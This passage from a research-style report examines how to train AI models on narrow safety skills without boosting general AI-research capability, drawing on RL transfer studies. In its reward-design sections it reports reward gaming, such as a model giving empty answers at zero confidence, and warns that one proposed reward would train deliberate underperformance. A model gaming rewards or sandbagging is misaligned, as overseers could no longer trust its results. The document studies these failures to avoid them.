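*H<sub>j</sub>* describes how the loss on domain *j* curves. Its term contains η squared, so it is negligible for a small enough step. The loss on domain *j* then changes by about −η⟨*g<sub>t</sub>*, *g<sub>j</sub>*⟩, which a designer can calculate from the two gradients without taking the step.

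Suppose a model has two weights, the step size is 0.01, and the gradient on AI research tasks is (1, 2). Skill A has the gradient (3, 1), so a step on skill A lowers its own loss by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10 and the AI research loss by 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05. Skill B has the gradient (3, −1), so a step on skill B also lowers its own loss by 0.10, but it lowers the AI research loss by only 0.01 × (3 − 2) = 0.01, a fifth as much as a step on skill A does.

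A real model has billions of weights. To save work, Yang and colleagues use only the gradients of the last four layers and compress each one to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. They keep a running average for each domain and compare the averages by their cosine:

$$\cos(g_t, g_j) = \frac{\langle g_t, g_j \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

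The cosine measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. In the example, it is 0.71 between skill A and AI research, and 0.14 between skill B and AI research. The whole procedure added about one second to a 115-second training step.

The curriculum worked moderately well. Yang and colleagues tested it on 14 benchmarks and averaged the scores by domain. Qwen3-1.7B reached 33.9% with the curriculum, compared with 31.8% when it trained on randomly chosen domains. Llama3.2-3B reached 31.3% with the curriculum and 29.2% with random domains. A version that considered only how much the model was currently learning from each domain did worse than the full curriculum on both models, so the gradients seem to contain useful information about transfer.

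They also found that the domains a model learns from most are not always the ones whose gradients agree best with those of other domains. Science gave a strong learning signal, but its gradients agreed only moderately with the others, while logic gave a weak signal and agreed well. This is mildly encouraging for safety training, which needs skills that a model can learn quickly without improving much at anything else.

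### Choosing skills that align little with AI research

A safety designer could use the same calculation in reverse, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. The designer would collect AI research tasks, compute the model's gradient on them without updating the model, and compare it with the gradient for each candidate skill. They would then prefer the skills whose gradients align least with the research gradient, and repeat the comparison during training because the gradients change as the model does.

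One of the paper's results suggests that the reversed method could miss a lot of spillover. The gradients for maths and code had negative cosines with those for almost every other domain, so the formula predicts that training on the other domains should make the model slightly worse at both. The curriculum therefore spent less time on maths and code than random choice would have, but scores on both were mostly higher than with random choice. On the MATH benchmark, for example, Llama3.2-3B scored 46.9% with the curriculum and 41.9% without it. The paper calls this "capability-level spillover" and suggests that the model got better at solving checkable problems in general, which the gradients did not show.

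The formula describes one small step, whereas spillover builds up over hundreds or thousands of steps. Its result also depends on which tasks are used to represent AI research. If the model always fails those tasks, their GRPO gradient is zero and no skill appears to cause spillover. The designer therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right, which may not be the tasks people worry about most.

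Noise creates a similar problem. A gradient estimated from a few dozen tasks includes random errors, which lengthen the vector without aligning it with any other gradient, so the cosine moves towards zero. Nearly all the cosines Yang and colleagues measured were within about 0.15 of zero. This did little harm to a curriculum that only had to rank the domains. But a designer looking for low alignment could mistake the effect of noise for evidence that a skill adds little to general capability.

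The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the AI research gradient in the example were (10, 20), its cosine with skill B would still be 0.14, but one step on skill B would lower the AI research loss by 0.10, as much as it lowers skill B's own loss. A designer should look at the inner products too. Even then, this method is best used to discard skills whose gradients clearly align with the AI research gradient. Low alignment isn't good enough evidence to approve a skill without a training run.

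### Large gains from unrelated training

Caution is warranted because training often produces large gains where nobody would have predicted them. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of these puzzles at a time. Training on games raised accuracy on algebra by 21.8 points, from 23.8% to 45.6%, and on cognition puzzles by 13.1 points, from 11.6% to 24.7%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy on algebra by 29.1 points. There were also small losses. Training on algebra, for example, lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, by 2.3 points.

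The games result is odd because the model hardly got better at games. In a separate experiment, training on several games raised accuracy on a game it hadn't practised from 0% to only 3.3%. Training probably got the model to use algebra it already knew, by making it work more carefully or answer in the required form. It seems unlikely that it learned algebra from games it could barely play. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in reward to this. The published tests counted only accuracy, but better formatting can raise accuracy scores too.

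*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful matrix for a safety designer, partly because it includes a model with 32 billion parameters, and no known study has published a full matrix for a larger one. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models (models trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions) on 3,000 tasks from each of six domains. Performance on maths, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on those domains directly. They suggest that the models had seen a great deal of maths, code and science while learning to predict text, so almost any RL could bring those abilities out.

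If they are right, the pattern is bad news for differential training. AI research is largely code, maths and science, so training on many other skills would improve a model's ability to do it. An unfamiliar safety skill would gain little from other training and would need its own environment. The pattern would also weaken Redwood's hope that training on easily scored tasks will improve conceptual work, at least if conceptual work is as unfamiliar to the model as logic puzzles were.

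Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training in other domains readily raised scores on easy maths and coding tests, but it raised them much less on harder tests in the same subjects and hardly at all on the hardest tasks. A designer who tests for spillover only with simple programming exercises might therefore overestimate the effect on serious AI research.

### Where the studies disagree

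Cheng and colleagues' results on simulation seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who used mostly the same data. Simulation gained little from training on other domains in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but gained 14.6 points from training on tables in Yang and colleagues'. The choice of test may explain much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues list CodeI/O, a hard simulation test, among the tasks that hardly gained. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on randomly chosen domains, its CodeI/O score rose only from 3.2% to 5.2%, while its score on CruxEval, an easier simulation test, rose from 15% to more than 34%. Averaging the two tests can make simulation seem to benefit from transfer when only the easier one has improved much.

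The studies also seem to disagree about maths, but their findings are compatible. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. Yang and colleagues ranked maths near the bottom, but maths can transfer widely and still transfer less than tables do. Huan and colleagues didn't train on anything else for comparison.

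Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a Transferability Index. Suppose training takes the score on benchmark *b* from *s<sub>b</sub>* to *s′<sub>b</sub>*, and group *g* contains *n<sub>g</sub>* benchmarks. The index divides the group's average relative gain by the average for maths:

$$\text{gain}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1\right), \qquad \text{index}_g = 100 \times \frac{\text{gain}_g}{\text{gain}_{\text{maths}}}$$

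An index of 100 means that the other benchmarks gained as much as maths in relative terms. For reasoning outside maths, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for the RL model, though recalculating it from the published scores gives about 84. Most of that comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a very large relative gain because the starting score was so low. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. Safety designers should report the gain in points on each test because, when relative gains are averaged, one benchmark can make spillover look five times larger or smaller.

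They also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Across more than 20 open models, RL usually transferred better, while imitation often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. After imitating maths solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base dropped from 69.2% to about 42% on an instruction-following test. Limiting spillover this way would also remove abilities that a safety researcher needs. RL changed the model's internal activity and output probabilities less than imitation did, yet its gains spread further, so a small change to a model can still cause a lot of spillover.

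### Starting model, answer format and length of training

The same training can help one version of a model and harm another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on code. The base model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the instruction-tuned model's score rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. When they read the base model's answers, they found that code training had made its output rigid, so the scoring program often couldn't extract its maths answers.

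Answer format can produce much larger errors. After Li and colleagues trained the base model on competition maths, its score rose by about 12 points on HumanEval and fell by about 26 on MBPP, though both test basic Python. A real change in programming ability would be unlikely to move the two scores so far in opposite directions. In a separate experiment, they trained the base model on logic puzzles, then changed only the template, the standard text placed around each question. The model scored 3.0% on MBPP with one template and 64.4% with another. An apparent gain or loss of 60 points can therefore occur without any change in the model's ability. A designer should test each copy with several templates and read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

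Some gains seem to come from RL in general. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on maths problems, questions from the web, and open-ended chat scored by a model of human preferences. Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 24.4 points after maths, 25.7 after web questions and 23.8 after chat. The maths run alone would have suggested that maths transfers strongly to code, but chat raised the score almost as much. Better formatting probably wasn't the main cause, because formatting errors on the MATH500 benchmark were rare from the start, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Chat isn't a true placebo, since the preference model may reward good reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random or deliberately wrong rewards also improved maths, mainly in Qwen models. Most of the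 experiments in this section used Qwen models, so their transfer figures may include a large general effect that a placebo run would reveal.

The length of training can also change the result. If Yang and colleagues used their usual batch size for the matrix, they trained each copy for only about 31 steps. Cheng and colleagues trained until scores levelled off, then reported the checkpoint with the best average over all their tests, which makes transfer more likely to show up. When they trained a model for up to 200 steps on especially hard maths problems, its accuracy on HumanEval collapsed after about 100 steps. A 31-step experiment would have ended before this collapse, and it could also end before some gains appear.

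| Study | Starting model | Training | Finding about maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B base and Llama3.2-3B instruct | 1,000 tasks per domain, two passes | Among the weakest sources of transfer |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B instruct | Generated puzzles, one category at a time | Algebra gains from games and algorithmic tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base | 3,000 tasks per domain, until scores level off | Gains readily from other domains |
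| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B base | Maths only | Spreads to code, science and conversation |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base and instruct | About 10,000 maths tasks | Helps puzzles, usually harms code |

### Using small runs to predict frontier models

The method used in these studies applies to safety skills on frontier models much better than the figures do. Maths training on small Qwen models raised coding scores in two of the studies and usually lowered them in a third, so there is little reason to expect any of the figures to hold for calibration or reviewing on a model many times larger.

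*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides the closest evidence on a safety skill. It reports training Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, which resembles finding flaws in an argument. Averaged over four seeds, the model improved on all four standard benchmarks outside the training task, though it had not trained on their questions or answer formats. The gains came from RL, not from an earlier stage of imitation. This is a reason to expect spillover from training reviewing skills, but the benchmarks mainly tested mathematical reasoning, which is close to what the model had practised, so the result doesn't show whether such training would make a model better at AI research.

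Frontier models might show less spillover than these experiments suggest. Their developers have already trained them heavily with RL on code and maths, which has probably produced much of the improvement that almost any RL would bring. A base model that gains 24 points on simple Python exercises from chat training has a lot of unused ability, but a frontier model may have little left for a calibration environment to bring out.

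However, long tasks with tools could increase spillover. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that earlier transfer studies, including those by Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, trained models without tools. Their models mostly answered self-contained questions. In the head-finding task described earlier, the model also plans, writes code, runs experiments and recovers from errors, all of which AI research requires. A designer can't use matrices built from self-contained questions to estimate how far those habits would spread.

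A designer should run the experiment on a model that has already been through ordinary RL, with the same tools the finished environment will use. If the frontier model itself is too expensive, two smaller models from the same family are better than one, because the designer can see whether the pattern changes with size. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But if training calibration causes less spillover than training reviewing skills in the smaller model and more in the larger one, the designer can't reliably predict which would be safer to train in a frontier model.

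## Building narrow tasks

After choosing a skill and estimating its transfer, a designer still has to write the tasks, which partly determine what the model learns. GRPO reinforces whatever distinguishes a model's successful attempts from its failed ones, so a task is narrow if those attempts differ mostly in the safety skill. A task can cover a small subject without being narrow. Logic puzzles are an example, because a model that gets one wrong has usually reasoned carelessly, and careful reasoning is useful for most other tasks.

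### Finding tasks in real projects

BlueDot Impact wants tasks that remove specific obstacles to safety research, such as trouble using TransformerLens, rather than just teach better Python. It suggests having a model repeat finished projects to see where it gets stuck. It also suggests that safety researchers spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool frustrates them, slows them down or can't do what they need.

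Both methods will also find obstacles that have little to do with safety. For example, a model can get stuck on an interpretability project just because it can't install the library. BlueDot's examples of log entries include a model that invents citations, one that can't trace activity through a transformer's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), and one that needs ten exchanges to understand how a codebase is organised. Only the residual stream problem is specific to interpretability. Fixing the other two would help any researcher, including people building stronger models.

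BlueDot advises designers who are unsure about difficulty to make problems too hard rather than too easy. Hard problems keep an evaluation useful as models improve, but they can waste most of a training run. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, only about 8% of the groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. At a success rate of 30%, about 94% of the groups contain both successes and failures.

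### Rebuilding the head-finding task

The original head-finding task, in a small two-layer transformer, mostly gave the model practice in ordinary programming. A designer could narrow the task with five design choices. These are proposals based on how GRPO assigns credit, and each has a drawback.

The first choice is to use a fixed set of networks. The designer trains, say, 200 small transformers, works out the answer for each in advance, and gives the model an already loaded network. The model then gets no reward for finding, installing or training networks, or for adapting code to an unfamiliar design, all of which are everyday work in AI research. But it might memorise the answers, so the designer should hold back perhaps 50 networks for testing.

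The model might also guess. A random guess among 16 heads would be right one time in 16, so about 23% of groups of four guesses would contain a correct one, and GRPO would reinforce everything in that attempt. The designer can make this less likely by asking for both the head that continues the sequence and the first-layer head it relies on, which records at each position what came just before it. There are 64 ways to pick one head from each layer, so only about 6% of groups of four guesses would contain a correct pair.

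The designer can supply code for the general parts of a task so that training doesn't reward Python and debugging skills. For example, one function might return a labelled table of where a head attends, and another might switch a head off and report how the network's predictions change. If the functions handle the arrays, the bug from the original episode can't occur. But functions that hide TransformerLens completely would also remove the practice that BlueDot wants. A reasonable compromise is to let the model choose which internal activity to record and where to intervene, while the supplied code handles arrays, files and plots.

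The designer also has to decide what should make the task hard. Some networks could contain a decoy head that attends to the right earlier token but has no effect on the prediction. Others could contain two heads that do the same job, so that switching off either one changes very little. A model that knows how transformers work will anticipate both. Making the task depend on this knowledge is meant to avoid rewarding long deductions, arithmetic and brute-force search. This only partly keeps the task narrow, because the model still has to check whether a head that looks responsible actually causes the behaviour, and that skill is also useful in science generally and in finding out why a training run improved.

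Short episodes are meant to avoid rewarding long-range planning, note-keeping and recovery from wrong turns. A limit of eight function calls would also stop the model from switching off all 16 heads in turn, a strategy that requires no knowledge. But if the limit is too tight, the model learns to make do with few experiments, which is another general research skill. Someone who knows the method should be able to finish in about four calls.

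Finally, the model gets few tools. It can call the two functions and submit an answer, but it has no web search, command line or file editor. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for choosing between tools or operating a computer, and the model has fewer ways to find the answer key.

Suppose the model makes four attempts on a network with a decoy. In all four, it looks at where the heads attend and notices the decoy. In three, it submits the decoy. In the fourth, it switches the decoy off, sees no change, and goes on to find the right head. The successful attempt differs from the others mainly in that test, so GRPO reinforces the test most. In the original version, the difference could easily have been that the successful attempt fixed an array bug.

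### Handing over the general parts

A designer can check where a task's difficulty lies before training. The model attempts the tasks once with only the basic tools, and once with the general parts (working code, a loaded network and a plan for the write-up) already provided. If most of the difficulty disappears in the second attempt, the environment would mainly train general skill. This check is a proposal, not an established test.

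If *s*<sub>bare</sub> is the success rate without the ready-made parts and *s*<sub>parts</sub> is the success rate with them, the share of failures that the parts remove is

$$\frac{s_{\text{parts}} - s_{\text{bare}}}{1 - s_{\text{bare}}}$$

Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of attempts with the basic tools. If adding the parts raises the success rate to 84%, the failure rate falls from 80% to 16%. The parts have removed 80% of the failures, and the designer should rebuild the task. If the success rate rises to only 28%, the parts have removed 10% of the failures, and most of the difficulty comes from something other than what they supply.

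The difficulty might not lie in interpretability, however, so the designer should also try the reverse, telling the model which experiment to run and leaving it to write the code. Both versions are necessary because the same attempt can fail for both reasons. Suppose a model writes working code half the time and, independently, picks the right experiment half the time, so that it succeeds on 25% of attempts. Supplying either the code or the experiment raises this to 50%, which removes only a third of the failures. A designer who ran only the version with the code supplied might conclude that programming hardly mattered.

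A more serious weakness of the check is that it only shows where the model fails now, while training can also strengthen things the model already does well. Experiments on very narrow training suggest this happens.

### Puzzles that improved mathematics

Knights-and-knaves puzzles are very narrow in subject. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven characters. They trained it for 3,600 steps with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.

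The model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. It also solved 67% of puzzles with eight characters, up from 1%, though it had trained only on puzzles with fewer. When Xie and colleagues tested it on two American mathematics competitions, its score rose by 125% on AIME and by 38% on the easier AMC, though the training had contained no competition problems.

These gains are relative, so they look large when the starting score is low, and the paper shows the underlying scores only in a graph. Still, the improvement in both competitions suggests that the model learned something more general than how to solve the puzzles. During the first 1,000 training steps, its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often.

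Later studies mostly confirm that training on puzzles improves maths. Li and colleagues found that it improved maths but not coding, a difference that would matter to a designer worried about AI research. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on logic tasks alone raised scores by 13.3 points on cognition puzzles and 9.1 points on graph problems. There is less evidence that other training improves logic. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but other training left it at roughly 30%. Training a skill can therefore improve other skills, even if that skill improves little without direct training.

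In the most detailed follow-up, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether puzzle training lets a model solve maths problems that it couldn't solve before, or just makes it more reliable on those it could sometimes solve. They gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model had 7 billion parameters and no earlier RL, and its new training consisted only of four types of grid puzzle.

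The model solved 16% of the olympiad problems at the start. After imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions, it solved 23%, and after RL on the puzzles, 29%. With a version of the RL that also rewarded unusual correct solutions, it solved 36%. There were only 100 problems, so each step is a gain of just six or seven problems, and the overall rise is better evidence than any single step.

They also classified the steps in the model's reasoning. Before training on the puzzles, the model explicitly checked its work about 0.1 times per attempt at an olympiad problem. After imitation it did so 4.0 times, and after ordinary RL 5.6 times. The model had already learned the mathematics in earlier training, and training on the puzzles seems to have made it search and check more persistently. This is awkward for the head-finding task, because the designer wants to reward checking a suspected head.

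Puzzles may be an unfair test of narrow design, because their difficulty lies almost entirely in general reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* trains something closer to a specialised skill. Its tasks are undergraduate theorems with one condition removed. For instance, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves a false statement, and 2 is the counterexample. The model writes a counterexample as a single line of Python, and a program checks that it meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate solutions to 1,000 such problems, then went through RL on about 3,500 more.

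The model's success at finding counterexamples rose from 0.30 to an average of 0.49 across four training runs. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, also rose, from 0.83 to 0.88. After imitation alone, the score was 0.82, so the gain came with RL. But RL started from the imitation-trained model, and the main results include no run with RL alone, so the two stages may have worked together.

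Scores on other tests rose by much more, but they are harder to interpret. The score on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, went from 0.13 to 0.65, largely because the original model hadn't put its answers in the expected form. Imitation fixed the formatting and accounted for most of the rise. GSM8K is a better test because the original model already formatted those answers correctly. The five-point rise on its school maths problems is modest, and a designer might accept it, but it still means that training on one specialised skill, with one-line answers and an exact check, improved mathematical reasoning more widely.

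It isn't clear why imitation transferred to maths in one study and not in the other. This may be because the grid-puzzle model copied long worked solutions from a stronger model, including its habits of checking and trying alternatives.

### Training on a single problem

An environment that repeats a single problem has about as little variety as possible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Their best-known example asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. They filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model answer each copy eight times, for 1,024 attempts per step.

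Training on the sail problem alone raised the model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it raised the score to 35.9%, and training on a single geometry problem raised it to 35.7%. The less varied training helped more outside maths. On a set of easy school science questions, training on the geometry problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

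Much of the gain came from tidier answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model just for giving an answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, its maths average still rose to 28.7%. That is about 11 of the 17 points it gained from the sail problem. The original model often repeated itself at the end of an answer and never gave a usable result. Models with more earlier training gained much less from the sail problem:

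| Starting model | Earlier training | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text prediction, mostly maths | 17.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Text prediction, mostly maths | 22.4 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 37.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Instruction following | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Instruction following, with maths | 35.6 | 37.1 |

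The last three rows are more relevant to a frontier model, which already formats its answers properly. But no model in the table has more than 7 billion parameters, and the distilled model still gained about 7 points from training on one problem.

The original model could usually do every step of the sail problem except the last, calculating the cube root of 2,048. Giving it the earlier steps would have made the problem only slightly easier, so the check with ready-made parts would have suggested that the problem mainly trains cube roots. But when Wang and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the cube root alone, its average rose to 30.0%, compared with 35.0% after training on the whole problem. The 30.0% was not much better than the result of rewarding readable answers. The steps the model could usually do already seem to have contributed about 5 points of improvement on other maths.

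This is one comparison on one small model, and Wang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. They suggest that the full problem gives the model more varied lines of reasoning to explore. If so, passing the check isn't enough, and a designer should also provide the general parts ready-made during training, even if the model can already do them, so that the model practises less general work.

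*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports that a single well-chosen maths problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects and more skills worked better than naturally occurring ones. The paper's goal is to maximise transfer. A designer who wants little transfer might instead choose tasks that use few skills besides the target skill, though that remains to be shown.

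### Environments aimed at one missing ability

BlueDot's method of turning failures into tasks has a close relative in work on AI agents. In April 2026, Kang, Suresh and colleagues, in *TRACE*, described a system that finds out which abilities an agent lacks and builds a training environment for each. One language model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts and draws up a list of abilities. For each attempt, it then records whether each ability was unnecessary, present or lacking. If *ER*<sup>−</sup>(*c*) is how often ability *c* was lacking in the failed attempts that needed it, and *ER*<sup>+</sup>(*c*) is the same rate for successful attempts, the system calculates

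$$\Delta(c) = ER^{-}(c) - ER^{+}(c)$$

It keeps an ability only if this gap is at least 20 percentage points and the ability was missing from at least 10% of all failed attempts. Another model then writes an environment where success depends mainly on that ability. RL in this environment trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be attached or removed.

Kang and colleagues tested this on 164 simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Their agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, solved 32.9% of them before training. It solved 40.3% with one adapter and 47.0% with four, choosing one for each task. After ordinary RL on the customer-service tasks themselves, it solved 37.8%. The single adapter beat ordinary RL by about four tasks, which could easily be chance, but the result with four adapters is more convincing.

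Training on an artificial environment for one ability therefore improved performance on the fuller tasks. This is encouraging for safety environments, which also have to improve performance on tasks more complicated than those used in training. To help the skill transfer, Kang and colleagues kept the same tools, rules and data formats as the customer-service tasks.

The four abilities it found are less encouraging because they would help in almost any job: reasoning about structured data, completing tasks with several steps, checking conditions before acting, and calling tools precisely. Kang and colleagues don't report tests on unrelated benchmarks in their main results, so the spillover is unknown, but these abilities probably help with more than airline bookings.

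A designer can borrow the method but has to filter the results. Suppose 70% of failed attempts at head-finding lack a switch-off test, compared with 10% of successful ones, and 60% of failed attempts lack correct array handling, compared with 20% of successful ones. Both gaps pass the threshold, but the designer should build an environment only for the switch-off test. Array handling is a general coding skill, so it belongs in the supplied code.

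### When the skill stays in the environment

The choices that make a task narrow also make it less like real work. Safety researchers study networks with far more than two layers, often without knowing what behaviour they are looking for and with no guarantee of an answer. Skills learned in the environment may therefore not transfer to their work.

Every statement in the counterexample study's training set was false. After imitation training, the model recognised none of 347 true theorems when prompted in the training style, down from 27% before. It had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed. This happened in all four runs. A model trained to review safety arguments could fail in the same way if every argument it practised on had a flaw.

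The reward determined how much of the damage RL repaired. With one reward, the model recognised 66% of the true theorems, and with another only 33%, though both versions were about equally good at finding counterexamples. A designer looking only at scores inside the environment would have had no reason to prefer either. For head-finding, the designer should include some networks where no head continues repeated sequences, and make "none" the correct answer for them.

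To find out how far the skill generalizes, the designer can test the model on a series of tasks, each less like the training environment than the last. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back networks of the same kind | 30 | 75 |
| The same networks, without the supplied functions | 22 | 58 |
| Networks with four layers | 27 | 61 |
| Heads responsible for a different behaviour | 25 | 28 |
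| Problems from researchers' own work | 20 | 21 |

This model hasn't memorised the training networks, and it does fairly well on larger ones and when writing its own code. But it has learned to recognise only one type of head, and can't find the component behind an unfamiliar behaviour. The designer should add more behaviours to the training set before making the episodes longer or adding tools, because new behaviours require more knowledge of interpretability and little extra programming.

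If the score had dropped mainly when the supplied functions were removed, the designer might not need to change the training, because researchers could give the model the same functions in real work.

A narrow environment can also improve general capability without producing a usable skill. Late in the single-problem training, the model's answers to the sail problem became a mix of correct calculation and unreadable text in several languages. Its answers to other maths problems stayed readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500, about twice its original score. A designer who saw only the garbled training answers might assume that the run had failed and taught the model nothing general.

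## Designing a reward that pays for the skill and not for general reasoning

Most graders check only the outcome. In the rebuilt head-finding task, the model gets a reward of 1 for naming the right pair of heads and 0 for anything else. GRPO then reinforces the whole successful attempt, whether the answer came from knowledge of attention heads, careful deduction or a lucky guess.

A designer could try to reward the skill rather than general reasoning by scoring a specific step, scoring the model relative to what its general ability predicts, capping the length of its reasoning, or rewarding its reports about answers instead of the answers. Researchers have trained models on reports of confidence, but they were aiming for reliability rather than low spillover into general capability. Step scoring, relative scoring and length caps are untested proposals for limiting spillover.

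### Scoring one step

Suppose the grader ignores the final answer and reads the record of function calls. It gives 1 if the model switched off the head it suspected before answering, and 0 otherwise. GRPO would still apply the resulting advantage to every token in the attempt, including the plan, so the designer also has to restrict the update:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} m_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

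The mask *m<sub>i,t</sub>* is 1 for the tokens that choose and run the test, and 0 for all others. This is the update from the start of the report with one factor added.

The model could learn to switch off a head, ignore the result and answer as it would have anyway. The designer can make this harder by giving the reward only when the final answer agrees with the test. A more basic problem is that the step itself may be useful for all kinds of tasks. In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B whenever its answer to a maths problem contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right. Within 20 training steps, more than 99% of its answers contained code, although the model had no way to run it. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by at least 15 points, which was the gain from simply making it begin every answer with a sentence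 about using Python. Models from other families improved little.

That grader improved mathematical reasoning without ever checking an answer, because it rewarded a step that this particular model happened to use well. The switch-off test is also useful well beyond interpretability, so how well step scoring works depends on which step the designer chooses.

### Scoring relative to general ability

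Suppose models with a given level of skill at maths and code usually find the right heads 30% of the time. The designer subtracts 0.3 from every score, so the model is rewarded only for doing better than its general ability predicts.

In GRPO, this does not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean reward cancels any prediction that is equal for all attempts at a task. In the first worked example, the four attempts had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting 0.3 from each lowers the mean from 0.25 to −0.05, but the success is still 0.75 above the mean and each failure is still 0.25 below it.

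The prediction therefore has to differ between attempts. For a reviewing task, the designer could plant ten safety flaws and ten ordinary bugs in the same code, and score each attempt by the share of flaws it finds minus the share of bugs. An attempt that finds six flaws and six bugs scores 0. An attempt that finds six flaws and two bugs scores 0.4, only because it missed more bugs. This reward would teach the model to do ordinary work badly on purpose, which is a bad habit for a model that people want to trust with safety research.

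It seems better to account for general ability when choosing tasks. The designer could run several models, drop the tasks on which general ability predicts success well, and keep those on which equally capable models perform differently. No model would then be rewarded for failing. But the designer would need many models, since correlations across a handful can easily arise by chance.

### Capping the length of reasoning

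Training on puzzles made models write longer answers and check their work more often, and these habits probably explain some of the improvement in maths. A token limit would give a model less room to practise them.

The token limit would have to be tight. Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and their models still gained about 24 points on a coding benchmark from training that contained almost no programming. But a very tight limit creates a safety risk. If the model earns the same reward while writing less, training may push it towards the opaque reasoning that Redwood Research wants to avoid. A cap is probably safest on tasks that need little reasoning, such as stating confidence in an answer after a short look at it.

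### Rewarding reports about answers

A narrow reward for calibration is harder to design than it seems. Calibration seems ideal for such a reward because the grader can score the model's stated confidence in its answer without scoring the answer itself. It also had a low correlation with accuracy on one measure.

The model answers a question and gives a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier reward is −(*q* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

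$$-\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The first term is largest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. An honest model's expected reward is then −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.24 at *p* = 0.6 and −0.16 at *p* = 0.8. The reward therefore rises as the model becomes more accurate, even though the designer meant to reward only honest confidence.

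The model can get an even higher reward by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. This gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of a set of reading questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence in them, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

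Fixing the answers keeps the model from raising its reward by getting questions right or by getting them wrong. The designer can have the model judge answers written in advance, or let it write its own and mask the update so that it trains only the tokens about confidence. Damani and colleagues credit the masking to earlier work by Stangel and colleagues.

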